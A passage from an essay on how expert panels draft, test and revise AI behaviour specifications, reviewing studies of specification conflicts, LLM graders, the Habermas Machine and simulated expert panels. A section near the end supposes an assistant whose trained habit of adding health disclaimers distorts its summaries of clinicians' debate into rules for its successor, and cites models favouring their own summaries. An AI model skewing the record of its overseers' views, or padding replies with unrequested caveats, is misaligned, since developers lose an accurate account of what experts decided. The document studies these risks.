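Zhang and colleagues then checked replies from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, using three models as judges. All five replies failed the check, or left the judges unsure, for 1.1 per cent of random requests and 5.1 per cent of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The researchers argue that if five very different replies all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. In one of their examples, assuming that a user means well conflicts with withholding risky information. But a request that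 pushes models towards breaking a clear rule could also produce both disagreement and failure, so the higher rate alone doesn't show that the text is defective. The researchers also found the opposite problem, in which quite different replies all passed. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused but only some suggested safer forms of protection, and the specification gave the judges no reason to prefer those replies.

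The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42. In one case, the assistant had used a made-up example to explain how banks assess loans. One judge passed the reply as educational, and another failed it because it didn't say that the assistant wasn't a licensed financial professional.

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) search the text itself for conflicts, without examining models' behaviour. They divided the August 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal authority, since OpenAI's ranking already settles conflicts between levels. Claude Opus 5 then looked for conflicts between rules in each group. To report one, it had to describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no reply could satisfy both, and show that the surrounding text doesn't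 resolve the conflict.

The model reported 13 clashes, and two human reviewers confirmed five. When the researchers stopped requiring such proof, the same model reported 221 clashes, of which three held up. When they just gave it the whole document and asked for inconsistencies, none of the ones it reported held up. Most false alarms came from overlooking an exception or example elsewhere in the text, a mistake that a tired committee could also make.

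In one confirmed conflict between rules, a developer wants only the translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. The disclosure rule could cause a similar conflict if a distressed user asks a translation service to translate a letter to his mother into Spanish.

Another confirmed clash is less convincing. A parent who has put her child at risk writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." Xie and colleagues say that one passage permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. But the first passage says only that the assistant "may" be polite, so an honest, kind reply without the reassurance would satisfy both. OpenAI's staff still responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

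This method finds conflicting rules but not missing ones. Engineers have the same difficulty with network protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) explains that a gap can't be found by keyword search and becomes visible only when someone specifies a particular situation. It also distinguishes silence, which calls for a new rule, from loose wording, which calls for a narrower one. The panel would need to write something new if the disclosure rule never mentions spoken conversations, but would only need to tighten the existing text if the rule covers them with "when appropriate".

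### What disagreement between models shows

Models also disagree when they only have to interpret a rule. In a study by He and colleagues, five openly available models read 1,000 real conversations and judged whether the replies complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half the conversations. One of the five rules with the most disagreement was to show caution and conservative judgement, which many panels would approve quickly.

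Models may disagree about those 20 rules even if the rules are well written, because one model may be weaker than the others or may have learned a different idea of caution in training. Xie and colleagues add that models and specifications change on separate schedules, so outsiders don't know which version of a specification a model learned from. Agreement can also mislead. If all the models learned similar habits from similar text, they may resolve a contradiction in the rules the same way, and comparing their answers won't reveal it. Five models might also agree about what "distress" means even when nine clinicians disagree with one another about it.

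Changing the text while keeping the models fixed gives better evidence, because if disagreement then falls, the wording was at least part of the cause. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes such a test at Cisco, a networking company, using definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations. With detailed definitions, including one of over 300 lines for harassment, the rate fell below 3 per 1,000 for the strongest models.

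When the models label a conversation differently, a model traces the disagreement to a section of the rules and drafts a correction. A person accepts or changes it, and the models label the same conversations again to check that the correction worked and broke nothing else. This routine is also sensible for a panel's rules, provided that the clinicians decide what the correction should say. Otherwise the models may agree on a meaning that the panel never chose.

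Long definitions suit models better than people. When three human annotators applied the detailed definition of non-violent crime, they did not all agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. Some annotators chose a neighbouring category, and others reacted to alarming words without working through the definition. If human raters will apply the disclosure rule, the panel should keep it short and concentrate on examples.

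### From expert criteria to automatic graders

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026) turned clinical advice into an automatic test of AI replies to people with psychosis. They consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists, tried draft criteria on three sample messages and rewrote the definitions that raters applied inconsistently. They ended with seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help.

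Each question comes with instructions about what counts. For example, a doctor, a helpline or the local authorities count as professional help, but a friend or a support group doesn't. The grading model receives one question with its instructions, the user's message and the reply, then answers yes or no and gives a brief reason. The instructions contain clinical decisions. In one test message the user believes that the police are plotting against him, yet a reply that sends him to the local authorities would pass.

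The researchers collected replies from four models to 16 messages, giving 64 replies and 448 judgements for each rater. Two people rated all the replies separately, with a kappa of 0.80. They then reviewed each disagreement together and chose one answer, and the study calls the result the "human consensus". Clinicians had helped to write the criteria, but Reese and colleagues acknowledge that neither rater had clinical training.

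| Grader | Kappa with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.75 |
| Qwen | 0.68 |
| Kimi | 0.56 |
| Jury (majority of the three) | 0.74 |

The jury did no better than Gemini alone, perhaps because the two weaker models could outvote it. Agreement also varied widely by question, with the jury's kappa at 0.97 for failing to suggest professional help and 0.34 for embellishing a delusion. A developer that reports only the overall figure would hide the jury's unreliability on one of the most dangerous faults. The sample for each question was also small, at 64 replies.

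Even a perfect match would leave the criteria themselves open to dispute. One criterion counts encouraging the user to continue the conversation as a fault. But Psychiatrist B, in the study by Jafari and colleagues, cared most about keeping the person in the conversation until he looked for help. A grader that applied the criterion reliably would mark down B's preferred reply every time.

### What the majority label hides

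Suppose nine clinicians mark 100 replies as adequate or inadequate. They are unanimous on 40 and split five to four on the other 60, always with the same four in the minority. The developer keeps only the majority's marks and trains a grader that reproduces all 100. The developer can then truthfully report 100 per cent agreement with the expert consensus, although four of the nine experts disagree with the grader's marks on 60 replies.

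The developer can prevent this by keeping the nine separate marks and reporting how often the grader agrees with each clinician, which here would be 100 per cent for five of them and 40 per cent for the others. It should also report results separately for replies on which the clinicians were unanimous and those on which they split. In training, it could give the split replies less weight, or send them back to the panel if the disagreement concerns safety. The same applies to labels that two raters settle by discussion, because a grader learns from their joint answer as if they had never disagreed.

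### Returning the text to the panel

By now an editor has tidied the rule, a model may have proposed corrections, and an engineer has turned it into a grading question. The panel can't vote on every small edit, so it should decide in advance which changes it must review.

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake | The editor logs it |
| Replacing a word or adding an example | Members apply the new text to the test cases, and vote if any verdict changes or anyone objects |
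| Changing "must" to "should", or adding an exception | New vote |
| Moving the rule to a section with a different level of authority | New vote |
| Turning the rule into a grading question | Members mark a sample of replies and compare their marks with the grader's |

In a document like OpenAI's, moving a rule to another section can change who can override it. When it is unclear whether an edit has changed a rule's meaning, the verdicts are a better guide than the editor's opinion, because an editor who thinks he has only improved the style is unlikely to notice the change.

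The panel should also record why it chose its words. Legislatures leave committee reports and debates that can help courts interpret a law, but He and colleagues observe that developers keep nothing similar for the principles they train on. Razeghi likewise recommends logging why one principle overrode another. For the disclosure rule, the record would include the wordings the panel rejected, so that nobody restores "when appropriate" a year later thinking it is new. Each dissenter should attach a case that shows her objection. Lawyers still argue about how much such records should influence courts, and a developer could quote selectively from a long one. The panel should therefore state that the rule's text takes priority and that the record only helps to explain it.

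A rule needs reopening when something relevant has changed. For the disclosure rule, that could be a trial result, a serious incident, a new law, a feature such as spoken replies, or a new case on which at least three of the nine members read the text differently from the rest. A better model is another reason, since one supporter wanted constant reminders only because he didn't trust the model to judge when a user was confused. Without a list of such reasons, the members who lost the vote may ask for another vote at every meeting, or the developer may keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. Repeating an old argument shouldn't be enough to reopen a rule, but a fixed review date, perhaps once a year, gives everyone a chance to raise what the list missed.

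The existing rule should normally stay in force while the panel reconsiders it. If the new evidence suggests that the rule endangers users, the developer should be able to suspend it the same day, giving the panel its reasons in writing.

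## Using AI systems to mediate, summarise or stand in for experts

A developer with forty rules like the disclosure rule will be tempted to give some of the panel's work to a language model. The model could mediate between the clinicians, help the facilitator run a survey, or replace the clinicians. Success at one of these jobs is little reason to trust a model with another. For example, a model may be able to write a statement the clinicians will accept without being able to predict what they would have said, which it would need to do to replace them.

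### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The members of a group never talk to one another. Each spends five minutes writing down an opinion, and a language model uses these opinions to draft many group statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by some of the developers, gives 32 drafts as an example. A second model, trained on other people's rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system counts these predictions as votes to select the leading drafts, which the members then rank themselves. They criticise the winner in private, the system writes new drafts in response, and they vote again. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

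The essay suggests counting the votes with the Schulze method, which elects any draft that beats every other draft head to head. When the nine clinicians ranked three versions of the disclosure rule, "in every reply" got the most first choices, with four. But five preferred the compromise (an early notice, repeated if the user seems confused) to "in every reply", and six preferred it to "only if the user asks", so the compromise would win. If the model wrongly predicted that one of the two clinicians who ranked the compromise first most wanted the notice in every reply, that version would win 5–4 instead. The members' own vote limits the effect of such errors, but they can't vote for a draft the system has already dropped.

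To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The other five preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

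Members' views also moved closer together. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, but it didn't change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the winning statement came from a human mediator. The private procedure may therefore matter more than the AI, and a human facilitator could use the same procedure.

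Encouragingly, minority opinions kept their weight in the group statements. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the round of criticism. Members' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

All 5,734 participants were members of the UK public, and they discussed questions such as the voting age. Only 200 of them formed a demographically representative sample, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all of them that way. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. The system doesn't check facts, so if all nine clinicians share a mistaken belief about crisis lines, the group statement may repeat it. The specially trained system did better than an ordinary chatbot model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to find common ground,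 though newer models may have closed that gap.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement without sharing every view in it. That is a good answer for a citizens' assembly but less useful for a specification. All nine clinicians might endorse "members differ on how often the notice should appear", but that wouldn't settle how often the assistant should show it.

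### Helping to run a Delphi survey

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tested a method that combines Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with small panels of senior experts. They first asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six published consensus documents on health, using only public evidence that predated each document. Their results section reports full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions, while their discussion gives 84 per cent of 32. Both figures may be too high, because Gemini could have learned the published conclusions in training, and telling it to use only earlier evidence wouldn't remove that knowledge.

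Six sleep clinicians then rated 20 statements about insomnia, and Gemini's rating was on the same side as the majority's for 19 of them. These statements came from one of the six documents, so Gemini may have had the same advantage. The exception concerned a newer class of sleeping drugs. The clinicians were cautious because long-term data were limited, while Gemini endorsed the drugs based on short-term results. Gemini also gave no reasons based on experience or practicality. A model could usefully summarise research on repeated warnings for the nine clinicians, but it has no experience of callers hanging up when they hear a scripted notice.

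For the final test, the facilitator used Gemini to help prepare two long questionnaires, on endurance and strength training. Six senior experts answered each in a single round, with Gemini as an extra respondent. Speed and Metwally report some form of consensus on 132 of 143 endurance items. On strength training, the counts for their three grades of consensus add up to all 159 items, although they also mention items that failed to reach consensus.

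Most of the agreement on strength training was "conditional consensus", which covered 94 items. The experts' ratings of these items varied, but the facilitator judged their reasons compatible. That judgement can be right, since a conditional disclosure rule, for example, might satisfy the clinician who gave the original a 5, and several of his colleagues. But it can also lead to a real disagreement being recorded as agreement.

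One facilitator made these decisions, classified the experts' reasons and judged how well Gemini matched them. Both authors did the work at Google, which makes Gemini. The study had no comparison panel working without Gemini, so it can't show that Gemini saved time or improved the result. It does support a modest use, in which the model gathers evidence and suggests items, and the experts rate them before seeing any rating from the model.

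### AI devil's advocates

Groups can also use a language model as a devil's advocate. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave groups a recommendation from one AI system and used a language model to challenge either the recommendation or the group's majority. The experiment suggested that groups could get better at judging when to follow the recommendation if the model challenged it. This is promising for panels that receive machine-written draft rules, though such panels usually have no right answer to check against.

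Soohwan Lee and colleagues (2025) propose a different use in *Amplifying Minority Voices*. A member who disagrees tells the model privately, and the model presents the objection as its own. A trainee could then challenge her supervisor without revealing that the objection is hers. But groups tend to benefit less from a person assigned to play devil's advocate than from a real dissenter, and they may dismiss an objection even faster if they think a program is generating it on request.

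### Fifty experts on one model

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, replaced the whole panel with 50 simulated experts, all run on GPT-4o-mini. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and they wanted probabilities for the doubts about one, such as whether a developer would shut down a dangerous model. They gave the simulated experts 40 roles, including economist and policy analyst, and raised the model's temperature, which makes its answers more varied. The simulated experts gave estimates, received the group's results and answered again, for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points.

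On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. This is a respectable result, since the humans may have had more recent information. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen. If 30 of the 100 events occurred, a forecaster who answered "30 per cent" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but those answers wouldn't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't.

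Barrett and colleagues also value the method's reproducibility. Over ten runs, the estimated probability that developers have incentives not to shut a system down was 67 per cent, with a standard deviation of only six percentage points. This shows that the model answers consistently, but it would do so even if it had learned something false about developers.

Telling a model that it is an economist changes which parts of its training it draws on, but every role uses the same model with the same gaps. Raising the temperature adds random variation around the model's usual answers, and averaging 50 answers removes most of it. By the earlier formula for shared error, 50 experts whose errors had a correlation of 0.9 would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

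In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) measured how much roles matter by running panels of five simulated experts on different models and comparing their estimates for a study of ransomware.

| Average difference between estimates | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different roles, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same role, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

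After feedback, five roles on one model would appear to agree almost perfectly, although a different model would have given a different answer. Using several models is therefore better than adding roles, but models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes. For example, the briefing for one question gave a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The researchers wanted estimates of the amount paid by those who do pay. With each of two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000.

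### Simulated and real panels

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their simulated panels with human ones. In a study of whether AI would help people write malicious software, two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one of those panels by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. Since the human panels disagreed so much, matching one of them is weak evidence of being right. Both models gave about half the human median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under high warming.

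Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, had less success than Lorenz and Fritz. They asked six cybersecurity professionals about AI at their workplaces and had six language models imitate them. The professionals often gave conflicting answers, while the models tended towards moderate, generic ones. The sample of experts was small, and several of the models were small or old. The task was also unfair in one respect, because a model can't work out from someone's job title and industry what software their employer bought. Lorenz and Fritz gave their models the evidence needed for an estimate, which may explain much of the difference in results.

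Judging the disclosure rule requires both published research and clinical experience. A model can use the research to estimate how users will react to a notice, but it can't provide a particular clinician's experience. If it tends towards moderate answers, it might also produce nine ratings near 6 when the real panel's ratings ranged from 2 to 9. The median would be right, but the developer wouldn't learn that the panel was split.

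Even a perfect simulation of experts would lack the authority to settle questions of professional standards or values. A prediction that psychologists would accept a rule doesn't mean they have accepted it, and nobody has appointed the simulated psychologists to decide what users should put up with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants worried about how little validation simulated experts have had, though many wanted to test them further. Tests against real panels can show whether the predictions are accurate, but they can't give simulated experts the authority to decide these questions.

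### When a model helps to write its own rules

Suppose the assistant that needs the disclosure rule also summarises the clinicians' debate, and that it learned in training to add disclaimers to most replies about health. It writes, "The experts broadly support reminding users that the assistant is an AI, with some concerns about tone." The summary leaves out the crisis line and the difference between a suicidal user and someone upset about an exam. An editor turns the summary into a rule, the developer trains the next model on that rule, and that model summarises next year's debate. The first assistant's habit is now recorded as the experts' view, though nobody intended this. Using a different model could have the same effect if it was trained on similar data or on the assistant's replies.

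Several experiments support parts of this account. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) found that language models' summaries of scientific papers were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain overly broad conclusions. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models tended to rate their own summaries above those written by people or other models, so a model that also chooses between draft rules might favour its own. People may not correct the rules a model drafts, since the PolicyPad groups accepted every rule their tool suggested. None of these experiments followed a habit from a summary into a rule and back into a model, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

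Tessler and colleagues looked for bias in their AI mediator and found no relationship between the slant of its statements and the direction in which groups' views moved. That is reassuring for questions such as the voting age. But their groups weren't deciding how the mediator itself should behave, and it hadn't been trained on questions of that kind, such as how often to mention that it was an AI.

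The model is still worth consulting. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says the company gets feedback on such documents from current Claude models, which can point out passages they find unclear. A panel can check a reported problem against the text, but omissions from a fluent summary are much harder to notice. It is therefore safer for a developer to have the assistant look for faults in a draft than to have it write the record of what the experts think.

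### Checks and their cost

If a model summarises the debate, the clinicians need to be able to correct its summaries of their views, as they could with a human facilitator's. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests letting members see and correct the Habermas Machine's predictions of their preferences. Nine accurate summaries can still be combined into a misleading one if the model puts the supporters first and the opponents in a final clause. A person, or a model from another developer, should therefore write a separate summary from the original answers without seeing the first, so that the facilitator can look into the differences. She should also quote each dissenting reason and say how many people gave it.

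She can test the summariser by altering a copy of the record. The panel voted six to three for the disclosure rule, so she makes a version in which six oppose it and three support it, and changes their reasons to match. If the model describes both panels as broadly in favour, it isn't basing that description on the record.

These checks can take more expert time than an AI mediator saves. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work while participants still have to read and write as much as before. Nine clinicians spending 15 minutes on each of 40 rules would need 90 hours in total. If a human mediator needed five minutes for each of two statements per rule, using AI would save her less than seven hours. Approving a personal summary for every rule, at two minutes each, would take the clinicians 12 hours in total. The panel could reserve individual approval for contested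 rules, but the main reason to use an AI mediator would still have to be better statements rather than saved time.

A simulated panel could save far more. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a normal three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The safest use of a simulated panel is to test the questionnaire before human experts answer it. The simulated experts multiplied the ransom figures, which revealed that the question was ambiguous. After the researchers reworded it, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median. A developer could use the same kind of test to find out that "distress" needs a definition before paying nine clinicians to meet.

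It is riskier to let a simulated panel decide which rules the clinicians never see. A developer that does so should send the clinicians a random sample of the rules it meant to skip. Even if they accept all 20 rules in a sample from several hundred, they might still reject up to about 14 per cent of the rest, at 95 per cent confidence. That may be tolerable for formatting rules, but the clinicians should see every rule about users in danger.
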